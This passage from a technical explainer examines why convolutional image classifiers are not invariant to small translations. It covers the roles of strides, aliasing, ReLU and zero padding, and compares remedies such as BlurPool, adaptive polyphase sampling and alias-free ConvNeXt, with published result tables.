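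Other translations may still leave the label unchanged, but the architecture does not guarantee it. In Zhang's test of VGG, equivariance held only for every second translation after the first subsampling step, and the spacing doubled at each further step. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues also found a periodic pattern in their VGG-16 variants, whose accuracy peaked when the translation matched the pooling stride and dipped in between. These peaks and dips remained even in networks with global average pooling.

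### How often one pixel changes the label

Azulay and Weiss tested six pretrained networks, three from the software package Keras and three from PyTorch, on 1,000 random ImageNet validation images. They made one-pixel changes in four ways:

- They moved a random crop of the photograph diagonally by one pixel.
- They shrank the photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it at random on a black background, and moved it by one pixel.
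- They did the same but filled the background with colours blended from the photograph.
- They left the shrunken photograph in place on black and enlarged it by one pixel.

The change was fixed in advance, with no search for a harmful one. The table gives the share of images whose top label changed.

| Network | Moved crop, PyTorch | Moved crop, Keras | Moved on black, PyTorch | Moved on black, Keras |
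|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 6.2% | 5% | 18% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.1% | 14% | 20% | 29% |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.8% | – | 19% | – |

A label can flip because two classes were almost tied, so Azulay and Weiss also measured the change in the probability of the original top class. For ResNet-50, the average change ranged from 0.04 to 0.093 across these tests. This average includes the many images whose label stayed the same, so near-ties cannot explain all of the flips.

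Strides explain only part of the higher failure rates on black backgrounds. When the embedded photograph was about 220 pixels wide, close to the size in training, the predicted label changed roughly 10% of the time. At 100 pixels, it changed about 30% of the time in the more modern networks. Azulay and Weiss attribute the difference to bias in the training photographs. The strides make the network sensitive to small translations, but training hides much of that sensitivity on images that resemble the training photographs.

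Azulay and Weiss also trained separate classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers and shifted the input by one pixel. Classifiers on early layers changed their answer less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. Both strides and nonlinear operations accumulate with depth, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

### Why ReLU can undo the benefit of blurring

Azulay and Weiss also worked out when a network with strides can still be invariant. Let r(x) be the response of a feature detector at position x, and let x₁, x₂, … be the positions that survive subsampling. The detector is "shiftable" if interpolation from the surviving positions recovers its response everywhere:

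r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ)·r(xᵢ),

where B is a fixed interpolating function. By the sampling theorem, this requires a response without overly fine detail. Adding up over all positions gives

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ)·Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K·Σᵢ r(xᵢ),

where K is a constant. The left-hand side is the same wherever the object is, so the sum over the surviving positions is too, and global average pooling gives an invariant result.

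A detector that responds only when a dog's eye is exactly at the centre of its window does not meet the condition. A stride of 2 keeps only the even pixels, so the response is lost when the eye falls on an odd one. A detector with a broader response can meet the condition, because part of its response always falls on a pixel that is kept.

In a purely linear network, enough blurring at the start would make every later layer shiftable. ReLU removes this guarantee. Suppose the layer after the blur in the worked example subtracts 0.75 and applies ReLU. The rows 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 both average 0.75 before this layer. After it, the first is 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25, which averages 0.125, and the second is all zeros.

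A better blur does not solve the problem. Azulay and Weiss constructed a similar failure for an ideal low-pass filter, which removes all frequencies above the limit and leaves the rest untouched. Chaman and Dokmanić give an example with no fine detail to remove. They take a smooth cosine wave 16 values long, sample it at every second position before and after shifting it by one place, and apply ReLU. The positive samples add up to 2.41 in one case and 2.61 in the other.

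ReLU cuts the wave off at zero, which creates sharp corners. These corners contain frequencies too high for the grid to represent, which fold back into lower ones, as Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2025) explain in *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Blurring again after the ReLU comes too late, because the false detail has already formed on the coarse grid.

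The simplest fix is to remove the strides. Azulay and Weiss trained two small networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both were about 80% accurate, and the one without subsampling was perfectly invariant in their translation test. However, removing the strides requires too much computation for large images. Zhang estimates that evaluating the later convolutions at every position would take 4, 16, 64 and 256 times as much computation in successive groups of layers.

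### BlurPool

Zhang's method, BlurPool, keeps the strides and inserts a blur before each one:

- Max pooling becomes a maximum at stride 1, then a blur, then subsampling.
- A strided convolution becomes a convolution at stride 1, then ReLU, then a blur, then subsampling.
- Average pooling, which is already a weak blur, gives way to a stronger one.

The filters have fixed weights proportional to (1, 1), (1, 2, 1) or (1, 4, 6, 4, 1), applied horizontally and vertically. In ResNets, Zhang left the first convolution unchanged because running it at full resolution would require a lot of computation, so one of the five strides has no added filter. The accuracies below are for ordinary ImageNet images, and consistency is measured on two random crops of the same photograph.

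| Filter | ResNet-18 accuracy (%) | ResNet-18 consistency (%) | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 85.1 | 76.2 | 89.2 |
| (1, 1) | 71.4 | 86.9 | 76.8 | 90.0 |
| (1, 2, 1) | 71.7 | 87.5 | 76.8 | 90.9 |
| (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) | 71.4 | 88.3 | 77.0 | 91.3 |

The widest blur filter removed about a fifth of ResNet-50's inconsistent predictions. Doubling the depth to ResNet-101 without a filter raised consistency by only 0.6 points. Blurring also raised accuracy in every architecture tested, even though it discards information. Zhang describes the blur as regularisation, a constraint that helps a network generalise, but leaves the explanation to future work.

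The improvement also extended to other small geometric changes. On short clips in which an ImageNet picture gradually changes, the rate at which ResNet-50's predicted label flipped between consecutive frames fell from 4.9% to 3.8% for translation, from 6.8% to 5.7% for rotation and from 11.3% to 9.5% for scaling. The changes between frames are small, so these results provide little evidence about rotations of 45 or 90 degrees.

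BlurPool adds little computation. On a small VGG for CIFAR-10, the largest filter that Zhang timed increased prediction time by 12.3%, including the time spent taking the maximum at every position. That network has no strided convolutions. With BlurPool, a ResNet has to compute several convolutions at higher resolution, so its overhead is probably larger.

Azulay and Weiss retested Zhang's networks with their own one-pixel changes and found a relatively small benefit. The label still changed in about 15% of cases when the photograph was embedded at an unfamiliar size, and in up to 20% on crops unlike the training images. They attribute these remaining changes to the nonlinear layers, as their argument predicts.

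### Adaptive polyphase sampling

Chaman and Dokmanić leave the aliasing in place and make the choice of grid depend on the image. A stride of 2 in two dimensions can keep any of four grids, which start at an even or odd row and an even or odd column. The values on each grid form a "polyphase component". Moving the image by one pixel produces the same four components in a different order, possibly displaced. Ordinary subsampling always takes the first one. Adaptive polyphase sampling works as follows:

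1. Split the feature map into its four components, using the same grid for all channels.
2. Compute the norm of each component, the square root of the sum of its squared values.
3. Keep the component with the largest norm.

In the worked example, the stride-1 maxima split into 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1, whose squares add up to 2 and 4. The method keeps 1, 1, 1, 1 both before and after the translation, so the average stays at 1. The average of all the stride-1 maxima is 0.75, so the result is stable but still contains an aliasing error.

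The outputs for the two images differ only by a displacement, which ReLU preserves and global average pooling removes. The guarantee holds without training, and Chaman and Dokmanić observed perfect consistency in networks with random weights. The rule for choosing the grid matters little as long as it ignores the order of the components. Five rules, including one that kept the smallest norm, gave CIFAR-10 accuracies between 93.9% and 94.1%.

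On ImageNet, they trained ResNet-18 with wrap-around padding and no randomly translated training images, then measured consistency under wrap-around translations of up to 32 pixels.

| Subsampling in ResNet-18 | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.9 | 80.4 |
| Blur of width 3 | 67.0 | 86.5 |
| Blur of width 5 | 66.9 | 87.9 |
| Adaptive | 67.1 | 100 |
| Adaptive, with blur of width 3 | 67.4 | 99.996 |
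| Adaptive, with blur of width 5 | 67.5 | 99.98 |

The shortfalls in the last two rows come from 2 and 10 images out of 50,000, in which two components had equal norms. All the accuracies are lower than Zhang's for ResNet-18, probably because the training differed, so the two tables are not directly comparable.

The gain in accuracy may not carry over to ordinary training, which includes randomly translated images. On CIFAR-10, adaptive sampling with a blur raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.0% to 94.5% when the training images were not translated. When Chaman and Dokmanić trained on randomly translated images, the standard network reached 94.3% and the adaptive one 94.6%, a difference within the variation between training runs. Consistency still rose from 97.8% to 100%.

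A prediction for a 224-pixel image took 11.88 milliseconds instead of 8.15, or 46% longer. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the norm with a selection rule learned from data and keeps the guarantee.

### Alias-free ConvNeXt

Camera motion seldom shifts an image by a whole number of pixels. After a half-pixel shift, each new pixel value is a blend of old ones, so the four components no longer contain the same numbers and the guarantee for adaptive sampling no longer holds. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) addresses this case by removing aliasing from the whole network. Its network, AFC, is a modified ConvNeXt. Shifman and Weiss later tested AFC on moving crops.

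Before each stride, AFC applies an ideal low-pass filter: it converts the feature map to frequencies, sets those above the limit to zero and converts back. The harder problem is the activation function, the nonlinear step for which ResNets use ReLU and ConvNeXt a smooth relative called GELU. Both create frequencies without any upper limit. Michaeli and colleagues replace GELU with a polynomial,

p(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²,

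and let the network learn the three coefficients for each channel. Squaring a signal at most doubles its highest frequency, so a finite increase in resolution is enough to contain the result. The activation then has four steps:

1. Resample the feature map on a finer grid, at least 1.5 times as dense.
2. Apply the polynomial at every point.
3. Remove all frequencies above the limit of the original grid.
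4. Return to the original grid.

A factor of 1.5 is enough even though the frequencies can double, because the detail that folds back on the finer grid lands above the original limit, where step 3 removes it. Michaeli and colleagues also had to change the normalisation layers and use wrap-around padding.

Three versions of ConvNeXt were trained on ImageNet, all with wrap-around padding. The worst-case accuracy in the table is measured over wrap-around translations of up to about 31 pixels in each direction.

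| Measure (%) | ConvNeXt | With adaptive sampling | AFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unmoved images | 82.1 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Consistency, whole-pixel translation | 94.8 | 99.998 | 100 |
| Consistency, half-pixel translation | 92.0 | 93.2 | 100 |
| Worst-case accuracy, whole pixels | 76.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Worst-case accuracy, half-pixel steps | 73.7 | 79.7 | 81.0 |

Adaptive sampling is the better choice if only whole-pixel translations matter, because it is as stable as AFC and one point more accurate. AFC is better if half-pixel translations matter too. In a further test, with translations of at most one pixel in steps as fine as a twelfth of a pixel, adaptive sampling scored 76.3%, below the unmodified network's 77.8%.

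Michaeli and colleagues added the changes one at a time, and their results directly support the argument about nonlinear layers. With low-pass filters before the strides, polynomial activations and alias-free normalisation, whole-pixel consistency was 97.0%. Adding the finer grid and filter around the activation functions raised it to 100%.

The experiment also shows that blurring in the wrong place reduces accuracy. ConvNeXt has no activation function before its first stride, so a filter there has the same effect as blurring the input image. Adding the filter lowered accuracy to 79.0%, and inserting an activation function before it raised accuracy to 81.5%. The paper attributes most of the remaining loss to the new normalisation.

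Training AFC took 418 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 84 for the unmodified network and 93 with adaptive sampling. Prediction took 9.16 milliseconds per image instead of 1.39. Michaeli and colleagues expect a specialised implementation to narrow the gap. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) extends the approach to vision transformers.

### Gaussian-Hermite sampling

Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, remove the effect of position inside each downsampling layer. They describe a feature map by its "moments", which measure how strongly it resembles each of a fixed set of wave patterns. Each pattern is a Hermite polynomial multiplied by a bell-shaped Gaussian curve, so it fades out away from its centre. To reduce an M by M map to N by N, the layer does the following:

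1. Find the position of the largest value in the map.
2. Centre the patterns on that position, wrapping them around the edges.
3. Multiply the map by each pattern and add up the products to obtain the moments.
4. Rebuild the map on an N by N grid from the moments of the N lowest orders in each direction.

In matrix form, the moments are

A = 4/(M − 1)² · Q′ F Q″,

where F is the feature map and Q′ and Q″ hold the vertical and horizontal patterns after centring. If F moves by some number of rows and columns, its largest value moves with it, and so do the patterns. Every product keeps the same factors, so A does not change. The low-order patterns vary slowly, which makes the layer act as a blur as well.

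This layer is invariant, whereas the other methods aim for equivariance, so it discards the object's position. That suits a classifier but not a network that outlines objects. The layer also centres the patterns using a single peak value, so the centre shifts if that peak leaves the frame or a larger one enters.

Singh and colleagues tested the method only on small images and reported no ImageNet results. On CIFAR-10, consistency was 100% in all four ResNets, the same as with adaptive sampling. ResNet-18's accuracy was 95.5% with the new method, compared with 94.5% for adaptive sampling and 94.3% for blurring. In ResNet-20, adaptive sampling and the new method were practically equal, at about 91.7%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the new method led 77.9% to 77.1%.

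The lead in accuracy is less certain than the consistency result. The average accuracies that Singh and colleagues report for the competing methods match, to the second decimal place, those that Chaman and Dokmanić published in 2020, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. Singh and colleagues also report two accuracies for their own ResNet-18 on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, 95.54% and 95.02%. With the lower figure, the lead over adaptive sampling shrinks to half a point.

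When Singh and colleagues timed the layers on small images, max pooling took 0.27 milliseconds, blurring 0.41, adaptive sampling 2.56 and the Gaussian-Hermite layer 2.71. This tenfold difference is for the layer alone, and a whole network slows down much less because it spends most of its time on convolutions. Singh and colleagues still consider the computation needed for large feature maps the method's main limitation.

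### Guarantees that require wrap-around

None of these methods guarantees an unchanged label when a real camera moves.

| Method | Whole-pixel wrap-around translation | Fractional wrap-around translation | Movement that brings new content into the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strides | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| BlurPool | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
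| Adaptive polyphase sampling | Guaranteed, except for ties | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| AFC | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Gaussian-Hermite sampling | Guaranteed, except for ties | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The guarantees also require wrap-around padding inside the network. Chaman and Dokmanić tested networks without it, training them on CIFAR-10 with ordinary zero padding and evaluating them on randomly moved crops. ResNet-18's consistency was 90.8% with ordinary subsampling and 95.1% with either adaptive sampling or a blur of width 5. Combining adaptive sampling with that blur gave 96.3%. Under these more realistic border conditions, adaptive sampling alone has no clear advantage over a wide blur.

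Feature maps with an odd width cause a smaller problem, because the two grids then have different numbers of positions. On images cropped to 30 pixels, adaptive sampling reached 98.1% consistency instead of 100%. A 224-pixel input avoids this in ResNet-50 because all five strides start from an even width.

AFC keeps some of its advantage under shifts that its guarantee doesn't cover. Michaeli and colleagues moved the crop within a larger photograph by up to 10 pixels and scored each image by its worst case. AFC's accuracy was 2.9 points higher than that of the unmodified network with wrap-around padding and 2 points higher than that of the network with adaptive sampling. The original ConvNeXt, which uses zero padding, had the lowest accuracy.

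Wrap-around translation is realistic in some settings. Moving an object across a uniform background has the same effect if the object stays in the frame, and many retinal scans meet both conditions. Turning a 360-degree camera horizontally produces an exact wrap-around. For ordinary photographs, no architecture can guarantee an unchanged label, because the translation may move the object out of view.

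Stability under translation gives little protection against other geometric shifts. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down, a network using adaptive sampling with a blur remained 100% consistent under translation, but its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 47.6%.

### How much pooling itself matters

Textbooks long credited pooling layers with making networks tolerant of small movements. Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, tested this by training VGG-style networks with and without pooling. On ImageNet they compared max pooling with strided convolution, and on CIFAR-10 they also tried average pooling and plain subsampling. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights.

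Ruderman and colleagues smoothly warped ImageNet images. They laid a 5 by 5 grid of control points over each image, moved each point by up to 10 pixels in a random direction, and stretched the image to fit. They then measured how much the warp changed each layer's output, relative to the typical difference between that layer's outputs for two unrelated images.

Before training, networks with max pooling were more stable under warping than those without. The networks with pooling became more sensitive to warping during training, and by the end the difference had almost disappeared. All the trained networks showed a similar pattern of stability from layer to layer. Ruderman and colleagues conclude that pooling makes an untrained network more stable than the task requires, and that training has to undo part of that stability.

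Ruderman and colleagues trace the learned stability to smooth filters, whose neighbouring weights have similar values. A smooth filter acts roughly like a blur followed by a coarser filter. Three experiments support this explanation. Smoothing the random filters of untrained networks made the networks more stable. Training on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 made filters smoother, with or without pooling. In artificial tasks, where each class consisted of warped copies of one handwritten digit, stronger warping in the training images led to smoother filters.

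These experiments compare pooling with other ways of shrinking a feature map. Every network tested still had strides, so the results do not show that strides are harmless. The experiments also measured average changes inside the network under warps of several pixels. A network can score well on that measure and still change its predicted label when the image moves by one pixel.

Zhang's experiments suggest that training alone does not make up for the missing blur. A VGG trained on randomly translated CIFAR-10 images had a consistency of 96.6%, and adding a fixed blur of width 7 raised it to 98.8%. With the blur, the network also learned smoother filters, by Ruderman and colleagues' own measure. When Zhang let training adjust the weights of a width-5 blur, consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% while accuracy held steady. Training optimizes for correct labels on the training images, and a sharper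 filter can help with that without being stable under translation.

*Benefits of Max Pooling in Neural Networks* notes that modern vision networks now have few max-pooling layers, if any. It proves that ReLU layers cannot fully replicate max pooling, but finds that natural images do not seem to require it. ResNet-50 has one max-pooling layer and VGG16 has five, but both networks halve the resolution five times. In Azulay and Weiss's crop test, the PyTorch versions of the two changed their labels at almost the same rate, 6.1% and 6.2%.

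## Padding, image borders and the classifier head

Removing strides does not make a network fully invariant to translation, because the image still has edges. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes a small CIFAR-10 classifier with two zero-padded convolutions, a stride of 1 throughout and global average pooling at the end. When 100 test images were shifted by one pixel in each of the eight directions, the label stayed the same in only 85% of cases. The classifier was trained for only five epochs on 10,000 images, so many of its labels were probably near-ties. But without strides, the changes must come from the border, where each shift removed a strip of the image and added a strip of zeros.

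### How zero padding reveals position

A filter's output depends on the contents of its window and not on where the window is. Zero padding undermines this by putting zeros in the window at every border position. Take a uniform grey image in which every pixel has the value 1, and a 3 by 3 filter with a weight of 1 in the centre, −1 in the cell above it and 0 in the other seven cells. At row i and column j it computes

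y(i, j) = x(i, j) − x(i − 1, j).

If a filter subtracts the cell above from each cell in an image of all 1s, the result inside the image is 1 − 1 = 0. In the top row, the cell above lies in the zero padding, so the result is 1 − 0 = 1. The output therefore has a line along its top edge, even though the image is uniform.

Suppose the next two layers each add every value to the one above it, which also takes a 3 by 3 filter with two non-zero weights. The line then spreads downwards:

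| Row | Image | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each layer carries the border signal one row further into the feature map. After a stride of 2, each row spans twice as many image pixels, so the signal advances faster. In ResNet-50 it can travel more than 200 pixels in total, enough to reach the centre of a 224-pixel image, which is 112 pixels from the nearest edge. A later filter can therefore combine the border signal with evidence of an object and respond, for example, only to a wheel near the top of the image.

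Responses can also be lost at the edge of the map. A filter whose only weight is in the cell below and to the right of the centre moves all content one step up and to the left. A bright pixel in the top-left corner disappears, while one in the bottom-right corner stays, so the largest value in the map is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) trained a network with one zero-padded layer, a single 5 by 5 filter and global max pooling to tell whether a patch was in the top-left or the bottom-right corner. The network learned to do this perfectly.

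### Position signals in trained networks

To test how far from the image border a convolutional network can detect position, Kayhan and van Gemert shrank 3,000 ImageNet photographs to 56 pixels and placed each one in the top-left and bottom-right corners of a black 112-pixel square. They then added a black margin of up to 512 pixels around the square. ResNet-18 could still tell the two positions apart with a margin of 128 pixels, which is more than the distance from any point in a 224-pixel image to its nearest border. BagNet-33, a ResNet variant whose final features each depend on a patch only 33 pixels wide, succeeded only near the border. Networks trained from scratch for the task worked at the greatest distances. Frozen ImageNet filters worked further from the border than random ones, so ordinary classification training had strengthened the information about position.

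A network may also use absolute position when the task does not require it. In a second experiment, Kayhan and van Gemert trained a four-layer network to classify whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In training, the blocks were always near the top of the image when red was on the left and near the bottom when red was on the right. With zero padding, accuracy was 99.8% on test images that kept this pattern and 8.4% on images that reversed it. The network had mostly learned the blocks' vertical position instead of their left-right order.

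In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether ordinary ImageNet classifiers encode position. They froze the weights of VGG-16 and ResNet-152 and trained one extra 3 by 3 convolution, without padding, to turn the feature maps into an image that brightens steadily from left to right. The target was the same for every photograph, so a photograph's content was of little help in predicting it. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and target brightness, where 1 is perfect.

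| Features available to the extra layer | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The image alone | 0.012 |
| VGG-16 | 0.742 |
| VGG-16 with its padding removed | 0.381 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.933 |

On a plain white image the correlation for ResNet-152 was 0.994, so the signal does not come from the scene. The signal also grows with depth, as expected from the worked example. In VGG-16, the correlation was 0.101 for the first block and 0.657 for the fifth. The later blocks have more channels, which could account for part of the rise, but the correlation also rose slightly between the fourth and fifth blocks, which have the same number of channels.

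Some filters respond specifically to the image border. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) compared each filter's outputs in the outermost rows and columns with its most extreme outputs elsewhere, which excludes ordinary edge detectors. They identified 81 such filters in ResNet-50, or 2.0% of those measuring at least 3 by 3. A slightly looser threshold gave 193. When they replaced the zero padding with mirrored image content, the filters they examined no longer distinguished the border. One other filter responded along the second row from the top, where its window contains no padding, so it must have received the signal from an earlier layer.

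### Uneven padding and blind spots

In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) investigated a traffic-light detector that uses a MobileNet instead of a ResNet. It found a clearly visible light in one video frame but missed it in the next, giving it a score of 7%. Moving the image up or down restored a high score. To separate the effect of padding from that of the scene, the researchers fed in an image made entirely of zeros and averaged each layer's feature maps. Lines appeared along the borders, thickened from layer to layer and, from about the eighth layer, spread inwards. They lowered the traffic-light score in a band across the upper part of the image, where the detector had failed.

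The lines differed from side to side, and Alsallakh and colleagues attribute part of this asymmetry to strides. If a row has six values in positions 1 to 6 and padding zeros in positions 0 and 7, a filter of width 3 with a stride of 2 covers positions 0–2, 2–4 and 4–6. It therefore includes the left zero but not the right one. If the row has seven values, the filter also covers positions 6–8 and includes both zeros.

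With a 224-pixel image, all five of ResNet-50's strided steps start from an even width, so the padding is uneven at each step, with more zeros at the top and left. The filters adapt to this in training, and their average weights become lopsided near the strided layers. Padding is even at all five steps only if the width is one more than a multiple of 32, such as 225. Alsallakh and colleagues therefore added one row and one column of constant pixels, on randomly chosen sides, and retrained the networks.

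| Accuracy (%) | 224 pixels | 225 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.93 | 70.27 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.30 | 73.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.65 | 76.01 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37 | 77.67 |
| MobileNet | 68.19 | 68.80 |

The gain is small but appears in every network. Applying padding evenly may not be the only cause, because a 225-pixel image also gives a final map of 8 by 8 positions instead of 7 by 7. The comparison covers only accuracy on ordinary images, so it does not show how much uneven padding contributes to failures under translation. VGG networks avoid the problem at 224 pixels because their pooling layers use 2 by 2 windows without padding.

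### Flattening or averaging the last feature map

The convolutional part of VGG-16 ends with a map of 7 by 7 positions and 512 channels. Its original head flattens this map into a list of 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 numbers, and a dense layer gives each number its own weight. If x(i, j, c) is the value at position (i, j) in channel c, each output of that layer has the form

Σ w(i, j, c)·x(i, j, c), summed over i, j and c.

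With global average pooling, the head receives only the 512 channel means m(c) and computes

Σ v(c)·m(c), summed over c.

Suppose an object moves by 32 pixels, so that a feature with the value 1 moves to the neighbouring cell. If the two cells have weights of 0.8 and −0.3 in the flattened version, the feature's contribution changes from 0.8 to −0.3. In the averaged version, the contribution is v(c)/49 in both cells, because averaging is equivalent to forcing all 49 weights of a channel to be equal. Training on translated images may bring the weights of a dense layer closer together, but the design does not require this.

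Alabau-Bosque and colleagues measured the difference in 2026 by changing the head of a pretrained VGG-16. They used 60,000 training and 10,000 test images from 160 ImageNet classes, and translations of up to 50 pixels in each direction. The loss in the table is the accuracy on centred images minus the accuracy on translated ones, averaged over all translations.

| Variant | Input to the final layer | Trainable parameters | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
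|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Flattened last map | 5,243,040 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Final | Channel means of the last map | 82,080 | 0.664 | 0.06 |
| Multi | Channel means after each of the five pooling layers | 235,680 | 0.636 | 0.05 |
| Flat | Flattened last map and the channel means | 5,478,560 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

The parameter count for Base is exactly what a single layer needs to connect an 8 by 8 by 512 map to 160 classes, so Base lacks the large hidden layers of the original VGG-16. Base and Final therefore differ only in whether they flatten or average the map. The advertised reduction from 138 million parameters to 14 million is relative to the original VGG-16, not to Base.

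Flat is the most informative variant. It has all the averages that Multi has, but its loss is still 0.09 because it also keeps the weights tied to position. Adding stable features is therefore not enough if the classifier can still rely on unstable ones.

Averaging leaves a loss of five or six percentage points. Every translation of the mosaics wraps around, so an ideal network would have lost nothing. The remaining loss must come from the convolutional part, which uses zero padding and strides, and the periodic pattern in the accuracy suggests that the strides are responsible. Averaging did not help with rotation or scaling. At 20 degrees of rotation, Base and Flat were the most robust variants, with accuracies above 0.62.

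ResNets already use global average pooling, so a dense head cannot explain their failures. The head also seems to matter little for the smallest translations. The PyTorch versions of VGG16, which flattens its final feature map, and ResNet-50, which averages it, were about equally sensitive to one-pixel shifts of a crop.

### Position that survives averaging

Global average pooling discards the location of a response within a channel but preserves which channel responded. For example, one channel might respond to wheels near the top of the image and another to wheels near the bottom, each by combining a wheel detector with a border signal. The two channel means then indicate whether the wheel is near the top or the bottom.

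*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) tested whether position information survives global average pooling. The researchers placed each CIFAR-10 picture in one cell of a black 7 by 7 grid and trained a ResNet-18 to name the cell. The network's last layer was global average pooling, with one channel per cell, and its accuracy was 100%. When the researchers shuffled the channels after pooling and trained a linear layer on the result, accuracy fell to 21.4%. The same shuffling lowered object recognition accuracy only from 82.1% to 69.9%, so position depends more on channel order than object class does.

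These networks had been trained to output position, which ordinary classifier training does not directly reward. In a supplementary experiment, Islam and colleagues therefore froze a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and trained only a small output layer. This layer could still recover the grid cell from the averaged features.

The best evidence that networks use position information, rather than merely encode it, comes from segmentation. In a ResNet-50 trained to segment street scenes, Islam and colleagues ranked the 2,048 channels by how much their mean activations changed when an image was mirrored. Setting the top 500 to zero lowered the overlap between predicted and true regions from 74.0% to 64.7%, while zeroing 500 random channels lowered it to 70.5%. Position helps with segmenting street scenes because the road is at the bottom of the image, so a classifier may depend less on such channels.

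The same researchers also tried to suppress the position signal by training on two crops of each image and penalising differences between their averaged features. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, this raised consistency from 70.1% to 85.6% with no change in accuracy. On ImageNet, consistency under translations of up to eight pixels rose only from 89.5% to 90.2%, slightly less than with BlurPool. The researchers suggest that a large dataset already teaches the network some invariance.

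### Other ways to treat the border

The simplest alternatives to zero padding reuse image content. Mirror padding reflects the pixels next to the border, replication repeats the outermost pixel, and wrap-around padding takes pixels from the opposite side. Full convolution still pads with zeros but adds more of them, two on each side for a 3 by 3 filter, so that every cell of the filter passes over every pixel. With ordinary zero padding, a corner pixel takes part in only four of the nine possible products.

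In *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues trained a separate five-layer VGG for each type of padding and repeated the left-to-right brightness test. The table lists their correlations beside the accuracies from Kayhan and van Gemert's test with red and green blocks.

| Border treatment | Correlation with true position | Accuracy, heights as in training (%) | Accuracy, heights swapped (%) |
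|---|---|---|---|
| Zero padding | 0.406 | 99.8 | 8.4 |
| Wrap-around | 0.296 | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Replication | 0.218 | – | – |
| Mirror | 0.212 | – | – |
| No padding | 0.204 | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Full convolution | – | 89.7 | 89.7 |

The two studies appear to disagree about networks without padding, which had the weakest position signal in one and relied entirely on position in the other. The difference between their tasks probably explains this. Without padding, there are no zeros at the border to indicate how far a filter is from the edge, so a map of positions is hard to produce. But filters cannot be centred on the outermost pixels, so responses near the border can still disappear, which is enough to distinguish two heights.

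Islam, Jia and Bruce found that widening the padding of their extra layer from one zero to two made position easier to read, yet Kayhan and van Gemert recommend this wider padding, called full convolution, to make networks less dependent on position. Both can be right, because the border remains visible in each feature map but the total response to an object no longer depends on where the object is. A global pooling layer passes on only the total or the maximum.

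Kayhan and van Gemert measured consistency on a 200-class subset of ImageNet under diagonal translations of 1 to 64 pixels. They also combined full convolution with BlurPool.

| Consistency (%) | Zero padding | Full convolution | BlurPool | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 86.43 | 88.38 | 88.32 | 90.03 |
| ResNet-34 | 87.62 | 90.12 | 89.21 | 91.53 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.21 | 91.36 | 91.68 | 92.75 |
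| ResNet-101 | 90.76 | 91.71 | 92.36 | 92.86 |

The two remedies work better together than separately, as one would expect if borders and strides are distinct causes. For ResNet-50, the combination removed about a quarter of the inconsistent predictions. With only 50 training images per ImageNet class, full convolution also raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%, but it made little difference with the full training set. Full convolution makes feature maps larger, and training a ResNet-50 with it took 15% longer.

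Wrap-around padding is the only option in the table for which the convolution step of the invariance proof holds exactly. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) reports that wrap-around padding gave better consistency than zero padding for every pooling method tested. But it places unrelated content side by side, such as sky next to ground. This may be why it scored below full convolution on the coloured blocks, and why its position signal was the second strongest in the table.

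When Alsallakh and colleagues retrained the traffic-light detector with mirror padding, its average precision rose from 49.6% to 57.0%. They counted a detection as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. Mirror padding does not remove all position information, however. In the 7 by 7 grid experiment, networks that used it still located the picture 100% of the time, perhaps because a reflected copy of a nearby object reveals the border.

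Zero padding remains the default partly because it is fast. Alsallakh and colleagues put its speed advantage at up to 50% in training and prediction, but Kayhan and van Gemert found wrap-around padding no slower, so the difference probably depends on the software. More elaborate schemes compute the missing values. *Padding Module* (2023), for example, uses a trainable layer.

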